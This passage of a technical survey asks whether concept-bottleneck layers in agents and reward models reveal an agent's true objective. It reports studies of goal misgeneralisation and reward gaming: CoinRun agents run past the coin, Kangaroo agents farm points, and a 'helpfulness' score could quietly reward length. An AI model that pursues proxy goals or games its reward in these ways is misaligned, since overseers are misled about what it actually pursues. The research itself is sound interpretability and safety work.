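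On nine games, these agents scored about as well as ordinary deep networks or better. In Pong, where a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, the tree showed that the agent chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This strategy works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are over 99% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

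To test this reading, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Both their own agents and the ordinary networks then scored at the level of random play. Saliency maps had not revealed this reliance on the opponent, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. Removing the opponent from the list of objects produced an agent that could play both versions of the game.

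Delfosse and colleagues describe the fault as goal misalignment, in which an agent pursues a side-goal that coincides with the intended goal during training. But an agent that aims to return the ball and uses the opponent's paddle as evidence of where the ball is would fail the same test. The tree shows which evidence the policy relies on, much as the patch tests did for models that recognised a crow's tail from its head, but it doesn't show which description of the agent's goal is right.

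Another game, Kangaroo, is a clearer case of a wrong goal. According to its documentation, a mother kangaroo must climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Agents trained on points alone stayed at the bottom and punched. The reward caused this behaviour, and the researchers corrected it by adding a reward based on the distance to the joey. Their agent then completed the level.

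### Beliefs about rewards

Some concept layers do include facts about rewards. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a game with two landmarks, one of which is the target. Two cooperating agents earn more when one of them is near the target and an adversary, which is trying to find the target, is far from it. In each game, every cooperating agent also gets a random coefficient between 0 and 1 that weights its contribution to the joint reward.

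Each agent's concept layer contains beliefs about which landmark is the target and about the agents' coefficients. These coefficients are part of the reward function, so this design comes closer than the others to describing an agent's objective. The simulator supplied the true values as labels. The researchers also included a residual, which they trained to share as little information as possible with the beliefs. They did not let the reward alter the part of the network that predicts beliefs, which removes the incentive to distort a belief score to increase the reward.

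In some versions, an agent received an extra reward for predicting the other agents' beliefs. The figures below are average total rewards over five training runs.

| Version | Cooperating agents | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No belief concepts | 1.89 | −15.32 |
| Beliefs about the game | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| Cooperating agents also predict others' beliefs | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| Adversary also predicts others' beliefs | 1.64 | −14.01 |

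Whichever side predicted the other agents' beliefs earned higher rewards. Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary, and rewards don't show how accurately the agents inferred the coefficients.

Even perfect beliefs about the target would not reveal what an agent wants. A cooperating agent and the adversary could both correctly give "the left landmark is the target" a score of 0.99, even though one is trying to keep the other away from that landmark.

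Concept lists for other agents are closer to what a camera could record. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) gave robots concepts such as whether a mug is in the microwave, and the model recognised its concepts with 91.9% average accuracy. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) let agents in a StarCraft battle form their own concepts without labels, then named each one according to the part of the input that influenced it most. The names include "movement direction" and "enemy unit 1 tracking". This naming method can't identify a goal that is stored in the network's weights and never appears in its input.

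### Language models

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, added concept layers to language models, first to classify texts and then to write them. For classification, ChatGPT proposed the concepts, which for restaurant reviews included "overpriced" and "generous portion sizes". A second model labelled each text by how close its meaning was to each concept. A linear head predicted the text's class from the concept layer. On four datasets, the finished models' accuracy was either slightly above an ordinary model's or at most 0.6 percentage points below it.

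That accuracy depended on a correction to the labels. ChatGPT had proposed concepts separately for each class of text, and the correction set each concept to zero in texts from other classes. If "overpriced" was proposed for the negative class, a positive review that complains about the price gets a zero for it. The correction raised accuracy by one to five points, but it also put information about the correct class into the concept labels, much as the class-level labels did for birds.

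No short list of concepts contains everything a model needs to choose the next word, so Sun and colleagues added unnamed numbers alongside the concept scores. To keep the head from relying on these numbers alone, they trained the model to keep a classifier from recovering the concepts from them. The concepts were topics, such as sport and business news, or positive and negative sentiment. When the researchers forced one concept to a high value, the text matched it 76% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset. Without the training against the classifier, it matched 21% to 69% of the time.

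They also built a chatbot with four concepts. Two describe the user's request as harmful or benign, and two determine whether the reply is toxic or benign. The reply concepts resemble goals because they concern what the model is about to do, and setting them by hand worked 91% of the time. But each describes a property of a single reply. A chatbot might give a benign reply to answer a question or to win a customer's trust before a sale, and the score would be the same either way.

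Later work has changed where the concepts come from and what they control. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) uses a concept layer to control the proteins a model generates. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that many text models depend on concept lists that are fixed or proposed by a language model, and instead learns unnamed concepts at several layers of the network. None of the named concepts described here is an aim that a language model pursues across replies.

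### Two agents with one encoder

There is a general reason why such scores may say nothing about a goal. Suppose two agents act in the same simple world. One has learned to fetch a coin and the other to guard it. They share an encoder that someone trained only on concept labels, with two concepts: "a coin is in view", with score $s_1$, and "another agent is approaching the coin", with score $s_2$. Each agent has its own linear head, which gives the probability of a step towards the coin. With $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function, these are

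$$P_{\text{fetch}}=\sigma(2s_1),\qquad P_{\text{guard}}=\sigma(3s_2-1).$$

Suppose the coin is in view and nobody is approaching it, and the encoder gives scores of 0.98 and 0.05. The fetcher steps towards the coin with a probability of 88%, and the guard with a probability of 30%. This difference comes entirely from the agents' heads. The scores are the same for both agents because the same encoder has processed the same observation, so a person who sees only the scores can't tell which agent she is looking at.

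Write $G$ for the goal, $O$ for the observation and $S$ for the scores. Since $S=g(O)$ and $g$ is the same for both goals,

$$I(G;S\mid O)=0.$$

To someone who knows what the agent observed, the scores reveal nothing more about its goal, however accurate they are.

This argument rests on definitions, not experiments. It assumes that the agents share an encoder, that the reward played no part in training it, and that neither the concept list nor the input contains the goal. Experiments can show only how closely real agents meet these conditions. The Kangaroo agents come close, because a fixed formula computes the distance to the joey. In the same frame, that distance is the same for an agent that climbs and one that stays below and punches monkeys.

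The conclusion can fail if the goal is part of the input, as the owner's value was for the buying agent. Suppose a single agent is told at the start of each game either to fetch or to guard. Its score for "a coin is in view" might then differ slightly between the two instructions, especially after joint training.

The coin is in view in both cases, so the difference between the two scores is leakage. An observer could use this score to identify the goal, but only after learning which scores go with which goals from examples in which she already knew the goal. The concept's name would not help her, and might mislead her into reading the lower score as uncertainty about whether the coin is in view.

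The choice of concepts can also hint at an agent's goal. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents algorithms that find the concepts most relevant to an agent's decisions. Such an algorithm could drop "another agent is approaching the coin" from the fetcher's list, because it has no effect on what the fetcher does. A reader might then guess the fetcher's goal from the remaining concepts before seeing any scores.

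### Reading the head

One objection to the argument is that anyone who can inspect the two linear heads as well as the scores will see that the fetcher's head depends only on the coin and the guard's only on the other agent. The Pong agent shows that this can work outside an invented example, since its tree revealed a strategy that was not apparent from saliency maps.

How much a head reveals depends on the concepts it receives. When Delfosse and colleagues removed relations such as distance, their decision trees did worse on six of the nine games, but a neural head did noticeably worse on only one. The neural head could compute the relations internally, where a reader can't easily see them. A residual causes a similar problem. The last layer of Sun and colleagues' text-writing model is linear, but many of its inputs have no names.

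If a head is too complex to read, a person can test it by experiment, as Grupen did with the flag players. *Prism* (2026) did this with an agent that plays Go and assigns one concept to each position. One concept was active in 15% of positions, and replacing the agent's moves in those positions with random ones cut its win rate from 100% to 52%. Doing the same for each of sixty other concepts changed the win rate by less than five points. Such a test shows where the agent's choices matter, but a person still has to infer what the choices are for.

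Even a fully readable head reveals only a rule for acting, and different goals can produce the same rule. The guard walks towards the coin when another agent approaches the coin. An agent that wants to trade with whoever comes for the coin might do the same, so its head could have the same weights. Doubling every reward would also leave the best policy unchanged. A policy can therefore rule out many reward functions, but it never uniquely determines the one behind it.

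A seller may be able to set her price from a buying agent's decision rule without knowing the agent's reward. If the agent's head is a decision tree with a branch that accepts an undamaged object at any price up to 80, she can ask 80. But that limit may not be the buyer's reservation value. An agent whose owner values the object at 100 could have learned to refuse anything above 80 because sellers in training usually lowered their prices. The seller could then use the tree to predict the agent's next answer correctly, but she would underestimate the object's value to the owner if she took 80 to be that value.

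### Watching the scores over time

Another objection is that a sequence of scores can reveal an agent's goal when a single set can't, because the goal affects what the agent does and therefore what it observes next. Suppose an observer knows both heads and initially thinks each goal equally likely. She sees the agent take three steps towards the coin while nobody else is approaching it. The fetcher is 88/30, or about 2.9, times as likely as the guard to take each step, so after three steps the probability that she is watching the fetcher is 96%.

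When the score for "another agent is approaching the coin" is 0.95, the guard steps towards the coin with a probability of 86% and the fetcher with a probability of 88%. Observing three such steps therefore raises the probability that the agent is the fetcher only from 50% to 51%. An observer can infer an agent's goal from its behaviour only in situations where different goals would lead to different actions.

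This is consistent with the two-agent argument. The information about the goal comes from the agent's behaviour, and the scores record some of the consequences of that behaviour. Someone who watched the agent move could learn as much without the scores. The scores would still be useful to a person who can't see the agent, or who finds named concepts easier to follow than pixels.

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use this kind of inference in agents that play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver onion soup. The 44 concepts describe the partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile or putting one in a pot, and their labels come from the game itself. The researchers trained the partners with randomly altered rewards, so the partners developed different habits.

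They then sorted the training partners into groups according to how well they cooked with one another, and trained a separate policy to work with each group. They also trained one network per group to predict its members' intentions, and a general network to predict the intentions of any partner. When the agent meets a new partner, it compares the predictions and chooses the group

$$\hat\imath=\arg\min_i\sum_{t}\sum_{j=1}^{44}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(c^{\,i}_{t,j}\,\|\,c^{\,\text{general}}_{t,j}\big),$$

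where $c^{\,i}_{t,j}$ is the probability that group $i$'s network gives to intention $j$ at step $t$. The chosen group is the one whose network has agreed most closely with the general network so far. The agent then uses the policy for that group. It starts each game with a random policy, because it has not yet seen the partner do anything.

This method matched or beat a single policy trained with all the partners in six of the seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the room. Replacing the 44 intention concepts with 11 or 6 broader ones, or with the game's six basic actions, made the results only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was available from the partner's actions. An intention such as "pick up an onion" is also a short-term aim that cooks with different rewards can share.

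An older experiment with ordinary agents shows how a short-term aim differs from a lasting one. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks, and used a linear probe on one agent's activations to predict which landmark another would end up at. The probe was right 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and improved as the game went on. All three agents had the same reward, so the probe was predicting an agent's destination, not a difference in what the agents were trained to achieve.

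In the first version, the agents developed favourite landmarks. One agent went to the same landmark in 99% of the games where the team covered all three. A probe could predict this agent's destination by always giving the same answer, without using the inner numbers. The researchers had to shuffle the agents' order during training to make the probe's accuracy informative. A fixed preference can be part of an agent's weights without causing any variation in its scores.

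The seller has even less information if she makes only one offer and has never dealt with the buyer. Earlier purchases would help her only if the prices had been informative. For example, a buyer who values the object at 60 and one who values it at 100 would both accept a price of 50. To tell them apart by their behaviour, she would have to see how the buyer responds to a price between 60 and 100, which is the risk she hoped the scores would let her avoid.

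## Giving an agent's objective its own concept

The buying agent's concepts so far describe objects, markets and other agents. A designer who wanted people to be able to read the agent's goal could give that goal its own concept. Three kinds of existing system do something like this: policies that receive their goal as an input, agents whose reward is a weighted sum of named features, and reward models with a concept bottleneck.

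### A goal supplied as an input

A goal-conditioned policy takes two inputs, the current situation and a goal, and outputs an action. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), every goal $g$ has its own reward function $r_g$. Each training episode has one goal, chosen at the start, so one network can learn to pursue many goals.

The goal input shows which instruction the agent received, but training rewards success however the agent works out its task. If a bottle of salad dressing appears beside a basket only when the task is to put the bottle in the basket, a robot can infer the task from the scene and succeed without using the instruction.

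This happens in robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy that had the instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time across 24 simulated tabletop tasks, while one trained on images alone succeeded 44.6% of the time. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers replaced an instruction about a bottle of salad dressing with a meaningless string of letters, and the robot made nearly the same movements. When they removed the bottle, the robot still tried to grasp it at its usual place.

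Whether a policy needs the instruction depends on the tasks. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) trained a single policy on two sets of tasks, one in which the same scene allows ten different goals and one in which the layout reveals the task. When the instructions were unreadable, the policy succeeded 10% of the time on the first set, no better than picking a goal at random, and 82% to 86% of the time on the second.

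Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, changed the instruction given to robot policies while keeping the scene fixed. The action predictions in the middle of the network responded to the change, so the policies had not ignored the words. But the analysis suggests that the words only weakly influenced the final action. A concept layer could therefore represent such a robot's instruction correctly while the scene determined what the robot did.

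### A reward with named weights

Successor features split an agent's estimate of future reward into a part that predicts what will happen and a part that gives each kind of event a value. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) starts from a reward of the form

$$r(s,a,s')=\phi(s,a,s')^\top\mathbf w=\sum_k \phi_k(s,a,s')\,w_k,$$

where the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and arrives in situation $s'$. The features $\phi$ record what happened in that step, and the weight vector $\mathbf w$ says how much each feature is worth. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes $\mathbf w$ as the full reward model written out as a vector.

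The successor features $\psi^\pi$ are the totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards, with a discount $\gamma$ for later steps. Multiplying these totals by the weights gives the expected total reward, $Q^\pi$:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\phi_t\,\Big|\,s,a\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top\mathbf w.$$

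Suppose a courier robot has two features, parcels delivered and metres travelled, with weights of 50 and −1. The expected discounted totals are 3 parcels and 100 metres for a long route, and 1 parcel and 20 metres for a short one. The long route is worth 3 × 50 − 100 = 50 and the short one 50 − 20 = 30, so the robot takes the long route. If the weight on parcels is lowered to 30, the values become −10 and 10, and the robot takes the short route. A reader can see from the original weights that the robot would travel up to 50 extra metres to deliver one more parcel.

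*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that changing the weights in this way yields new policies from what the agent has already learned. The predictions in $\psi^\pi$ still assume that the agent follows the old policy after its next action, so the new policy may not be the best one for the new weights. One can estimate unknown weights from observed rewards while keeping the features fixed. *Task Relabelling for Multi-task Transfer using Successor Features* (2022) suggests that a few rewards should be enough.

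The 2016 paper argues that the weighted sum isn't restrictive, because a designer can always make the reward itself one of the features, but *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) calls the need for a linear reward a limitation. It is a limitation for someone trying to read an agent's goals, because a feature called "reward" with a weight of 1 fits any agent and so doesn't help them tell what a particular agent values. If every feature must have an informative name, a weighted sum can't represent the goal of, say, a robot that values a left shoe only when it also has the right one, unless someone adds "a complete pair" as a feature.

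### A concept bottleneck for rewards

Language models often learn from a reward model, a separate network that scores their answers. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has picked the better one. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model with a concept layer. Its ten concepts are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability.

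For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the language model LLaMA-2 7B first turns the text into a list of numbers. A small network then predicts a bell curve for each concept score, whose width expresses its uncertainty. Another small network reads only the prompt and gives each concept a weight, since safety may matter more in a question about medicines than in a request for a poem. The reward is the weighted sum, and the difference between two rewards gives the probability that $y$ is the better answer:

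$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{10}w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y),\qquad P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big).$$

Because the weights come from the prompt, the head receives information that isn't in the concept scores. This bypass is limited, since two answers to the same prompt with identical scores always get the same reward. But no single list of weights describes what the model rewards, so a reader would have to examine how the weights vary between prompts.

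Concept labels are expensive, because each pair of answers needs ten judgements about which answer is more helpful, more readable and so on. Laguna and colleagues therefore let the model choose which labels to buy. The best method was to buy those with the highest expected information gain. If $p_\theta$ is the probability that one plausible version of the model, $\theta$, gives to a label, the gain is

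$$\mathrm{EIG}=H\big(\mathbb E_\theta[p_\theta]\big)-\mathbb E_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big].$$

(The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.) If every plausible version gives a label a probability of 0.5, the comparison is a toss-up under all of them, so the formula gives zero. If half the versions give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the average is also 0.5, but the gain is 0.53 bits because the label would show which versions are wrong.

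The researchers tested this on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each from a pool of 17 language models. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, which were added 320 at a time. Over five runs, concept accuracy rose fastest when labels were chosen by expected information gain, and second fastest when they were chosen by a method that combined uncertainty with each concept's influence on the reward. Choosing the labels with the most uncertain scores made little difference, perhaps because some of that uncertainty came from close comparisons that another label would not resolve.

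The model predicted the preferred answer with similar accuracy under every method. This result is weak evidence that ten concepts can explain what people prefer, because the researchers calculated the preference labels as a weighted sum of GPT-4o's concept scores. This kept the reward interpretable, but it also meant the ten concepts determined the right answer.

### Leakage into "helpfulness"

In a reward model of this kind, leakage could mean that the "helpfulness" score also measures an answer's length or style. Suppose two answers are equally helpful, but one has 100 words and the other 400, and the encoder gives them helpfulness scores of 0.5 and 1.5. If the weight on helpfulness is 2 and the weight on verbosity is 0, the longer answer's reward is higher by 2, and the model gives it an 88% chance of being better. Someone reading the weights would conclude that length doesn't affect the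 reward, but a language model trained on this reward would learn to write longer answers.

Laguna and colleagues used joint training, which rewards the encoder for doing this whenever length helps predict the preferred answer. They warn that concept bottlenecks can leak, but they did not measure leakage between their own concepts. One could do so with the interconcept measure, using GPT-4o's labels as the true concepts.

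That measure would miss a fault in the labels themselves. If GPT-4o tends to rate the longer of two equally good answers as more helpful, the encoder can reproduce GPT-4o's labels perfectly and still reward length. To find the fault, someone would have to judge helpfulness independently, for example by padding answers and checking whether their scores rise.

### The reward model and the agent trained on it

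Even a reward model with perfect scores describes only what training rewarded, and the agent that training produces is a different network. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) makes this separation explicit. Its method uses people's comparisons of an agent's behaviour to build a decision tree in which each leaf holds a reward for one group of situations and actions. A person can read the whole tree. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains a policy on the tree's rewards.

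Bewley and Lecue call the tree a proxy for "fitness", the quality that the human judges have in mind. A reader can compare the tree with that standard and find mistakes before training an agent. The trained agent may still pursue something else, because its policy doesn't use the tree to make decisions and may have learned to seek something that only correlated with high reward during training.

### The labelling problem

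A designer might try to add the objective to the agent's own concept layer, with a concept such as "this agent is trying to collect the coin". To train a concept, someone has to supply its true value. A radiologist can grade a knee, and a mug's position can be read from a simulator. For an agent's objective, the available label is the goal the designer assigned, and that label stays the same even if the trained agent pursues something else.

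Suppose a company trains 1,000 agents, and 950 of them come to pursue their assigned goals. A concept score that always repeats the assignment is right about 95% of the agents and wrong about the other 50, the ones the company would most want to identify. An ordinary accuracy check would miss these errors and report 100%, because it uses the assigned goals as its labels.

Despite this argument, the score could be right about those 50 agents, because an encoder might happen to register what the policy pursues. But the concept loss discourages this by penalising any score that departs from the assigned goal. The argument's importance depends on how often agents learn goals other than the ones their designers assigned.

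### Agents that learned another goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, which it defines as a case in which an agent in a new environment still acts competently but appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. In the video game CoinRun, the agent earned a reward only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

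An agent that runs to the right will still collect some coins on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could be because its agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

In another game, set in a maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. After training with few keys, it went out of its way to collect every key in levels that had twice as many keys as chests. The labels "reach the line" and "open chests" would have matched the rewards but poorly described what these agents did.

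The coin agent's actor, which chose its moves, was also inconsistent with its critic, which estimated future reward to guide the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. A concept layer attached to the critic might have reported "reach the wall", which was not the assigned goal and did not match the agent's continued movement past the wall.

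More varied training can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how common such revealing levels have to be. In two of their three simple games, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated it from the right one. In the third, about 1% was enough. Rare levels can fail to correct an agent because they have little effect on its average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent with the wrong goal gets no reward in the 1% of levels that reveal it, its average reward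 is only 0.01 below the best possible, and training may stop before closing that gap.

Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret in exactly the levels that reveal it, so a program that keeps choosing high-regret levels will make those levels common in training. The researchers proved that an agent trained well enough against an ideal program of this kind can't be far from optimal in any mix of the available levels.

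The most advanced version of the method worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. But it relied on a calculation of the best possible reward, which designers rarely have. When it estimated that reward from the agent's own play instead, it did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests. The method also needs revealing levels, or a way to make them, and a correct reward in each. Where it works, the assigned goal becomes a better label for the agent's objective.

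### Preferences measured after training

Another option is to find out what a trained agent pursues and use the answer as the label. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, took the first of these two steps. They trained agents to fetch one coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then retrained most of them to fetch another. Afterwards they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 trials for each of 276 pairs of objects.

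For the 108 agents that trained without distracting objects, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often. The predictions were right for 89.73% of held-out pairs, even though nothing in training required consistent choices between objects the agents had never seen together. The scores often differed from what would be expected from the latest goal, because agents still valued features of their first goal after retraining. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the line and the gem, so a designer can't safely assume which feature an agent will follow.

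Brown and Young then modelled the objective as a weight on each named feature, so that an object's value is the sum of its weights. In their model, training raises the weights of the current goal's features until the goal reaches a target value. A simplified version with equally noticeable features, weights that start at zero and a target of 4 shows how an old goal can persist:

| Stage | Red | Black | Cross | Value of a red cross | Value of a black cross |
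|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| After retraining on a black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Retraining only has to add 2 to the value of the black cross, but half of that goes to "cross", so the value of the red cross rises by 1 as well. The label is now "black cross", but the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose a red one.

The full model uses 57 shared parameters to predict ten weights for each agent from its training history. It fitted the choices of all 298 agents better than the simpler alternatives the researchers tried. The researchers caution that they used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, and that adding up feature values may not work for more complex goals.

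These measured weights would be better concept labels than the assigned goals, and they weaken the claim that assignments are the only labels available. But collecting them took a lot of testing, with 27,600 trials for each agent. Anyone with the measurements can also read the agent's preferences directly from them, so a concept trained on them would be useful only if it also worked for agents or situations that nobody had tested.

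### Testing the score, or planning from it

A person can also test an objective concept by changing its score. If the coin agent has a score for "I am after the coin", setting it to 0 tests only the head, as with the buying agent's score for rival sellers. When the score is high, the agent might run to the right-hand end wherever the coin is, so the person would also have to move the coin, leave the score high and see where the agent goes.

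Such a test covers only the situations someone thinks to try. In levels where the coin is at the end, the right score and the wrong one have the same effect. A residual could also direct the agent in situations nobody tests.

A designer can avoid part of this difficulty by building an agent that has to consult readable weights before it acts. Qi and Zhu (2018), in *Intent-aware Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed flying robots that watch a simulated town and choose which building, crossroads or person to monitor. Each robot predicts what the others intend to do, gives every available goal $k$ a value, and pursues the goal with the highest:

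$$u_k=\theta_k+\sum_{j}\sum_l\theta_{k,jl}\,p_{jl}.$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the value of goal $k$ on its own, $p_{jl}$ is the probability that robot or person $j$ is pursuing goal $l$, and $\theta_{k,jl}$ is the effect that pursuit would have on the value of goal $k$. Suppose watching the bank is worth 5, watching the station is worth 4, and a teammate who watches the bank lowers its value by 3. If the teammate is 80% likely to watch the bank, its value falls to 5 − 0.8 × 3 = 2.6, so the robot goes to the station. The robot learns these numbers from rewards, without anyone labeling them, because the formula fixes what each one does.

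This answers the labelling argument for the choice of goal, but the numbers may still be hard to interpret. The values estimate long-run reward, so a high value for the bank could mean that the robot's reward depends on the bank itself or that watching it has usually led to something else that is rewarded. An agent like the key collector could have a high value for "get a key" for the second reason. The names must also be accurate. If a "helpfulness" score also encodes length through leakage, a planner that maximises it will pursue length too, but the weights will show only "helpfulness".

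### Different rewards, same behaviour

A policy never determines a unique reward, which also limits what measured preferences and learned weights can reveal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out the extreme case in 2000, which is that every policy is optimal if every outcome has a reward of zero, so a reward of zero is consistent with anything an agent does. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several rewards can often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. They characterise what remains ambiguous for several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of behaviours.

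Potential-based shaping produces a whole family of such rewards. Give every situation $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, with zero for the end of the episode, and change the reward for each step to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Suppose that $\gamma=0.9$ and that an agent can go through a garden to a coin worth 10 or through a hall to a door worth 6. Let the hall have a potential of 10 and every other place a potential of 0.

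| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to garden | 0 | 0 |
| Garden to coin | 10 | 10 |
| Start to hall | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Hall to door | 6 | 6 + 0 − 10 = −4 |

Under the original reward, the route to the door is worth 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Under the shaped reward it is worth 9 + 0.9 × (−4), which is also 5.4. The route to the coin is worth 9 under both rewards, so the agent goes to the coin in both cases. A reader of the shaped reward might think the agent likes the hall and dislikes the door, though nothing in the original reward suggests either.

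This works for any potentials because the extra terms cancel along a route. Every potential that the agent gains on entering a place disappears when it leaves, and only the potential of the starting point remains:

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^tR'_t=\sum_t\gamma^tR_t-\Phi(s_0).$$

All routes start at the same point, so the change never affects which route is best. If both agents plan perfectly, no behavioural test could distinguish an agent with one reward from an agent with the other.

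If the agents might plan badly, even more rewards fit their behavior, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018. An agent that walks to the coin could value it and choose the best option, or it could have the opposite values and always choose the worst. Reading a goal from the agent's weights therefore requires knowing how the agent uses them to choose. This is easier with an agent like Qi and Zhu's because its designers fixed the rule that it picks the option with the highest value.

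Langosco and colleagues distinguish ambiguity that never affects behaviour from ambiguity that more varied situations could resolve. Rescaling and shaping a reward are examples of the first kind. The coin at the right-hand end of the level is an example of the second, because moving the coin shows whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level. A concept designer can reduce the second kind with better tests. For the first, she has to choose a convention, such as fixing the weight on money at 1 and allowing no rewards for passing through a place. The convention doesn't change the trade-offs the agent would accept, including the price at which it would walk away.

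## Giving a reservation value its own concept

To set her price, the seller needs to know only the highest price the buyer would accept, and a designer could give that number its own concept in the buying agent. For the buyers who valued the object at 60 or 100, this price was the object's value, because they could buy it from nobody else. A buyer with an alternative will stop at a lower price.

### One objective, two reservation prices

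Suppose a buyer values an object at 100 and the seller has made him a final offer. Instead of accepting, he can pay 5 to search elsewhere. With probability $p$ he finds the same object for 70 and gains 30, and otherwise he finds nothing. If he cares only about his average gain, the search is worth $30p-5$. This is his outside option, the best he can expect without a deal.

Buying from the seller at a price $x$ gains him $100-x$. He should accept if that is at least as much as the search is worth, so his reservation price is

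$$r=100-(30p-5)=105-30p.$$

(If $p$ is below one sixth, the search costs more than it is worth, and his reservation price is 100.)

| Chance of finding the object | Value of the outside option | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24 − 5 = 19 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 15 − 5 = 10 | 90 |

The buyer's objective is the same in both rows. If he hears during the negotiation that the other shop is running low, his reservation price can rise from 81 to 90 without any change in what he wants. His reservation price depends on what he believes, even if he is wrong. If he thinks the chance is 0.8 when it is 0.5, he will refuse an offer of 85, even though accepting would gain him 15 and the search is worth only 10.

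Different objectives can also produce the same reservation price. A buyer who values the object at 82 and has an even chance of finding it elsewhere has an outside option worth 0.5 × 12 − 5 = 1, so he too would pay up to 81. From a score of 81, the seller could learn the most that either buyer would pay, but not how much he values the object. If the search is likely to succeed, the object's value has little effect on the reservation price. With $p=0.8$, raising the value from 100 to 110 raises the reservation price only from 81 to 83.

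### A number that doesn't depend on the scale of utility

A reservation price is easier to define than the objective behind it in one respect, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities. Doubling every utility in the first row of the table makes the search worth 38 and buying at a price $x$ worth $2(100-x)$, but the two are still equal at 81. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change the price either. A designer can therefore label the reservation price without first choosing a scale, which she would have to do for the agent's utility function because choices can't reveal one.

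A reservation value is also in units of money, so it can be compared between agents. If a seller would accept as little as 70 and a buyer would pay up to 81, there is room for a deal. If each side's utility has its own scale, utilities of 38 and 19 don't show which side gains more from a deal.

Changing the scale unevenly does change the reservation price. The search is a gamble that gains 25 with probability 0.8 and loses 5 with probability 0.2. For a buyer who counts losses double, it is worth 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 10 = 18, so his reservation price is 82. This is a real difference in what he wants, because he would accept an offer of 82 that the first buyer would refuse.

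One can measure a buyer's reservation price by finding the highest final offer the buyer accepts. The offer has to be final because a buyer who refuses an earlier one, like the agent that learned to refuse anything above 80, may only be waiting for a lower price.

### Reservation prices that researchers assign

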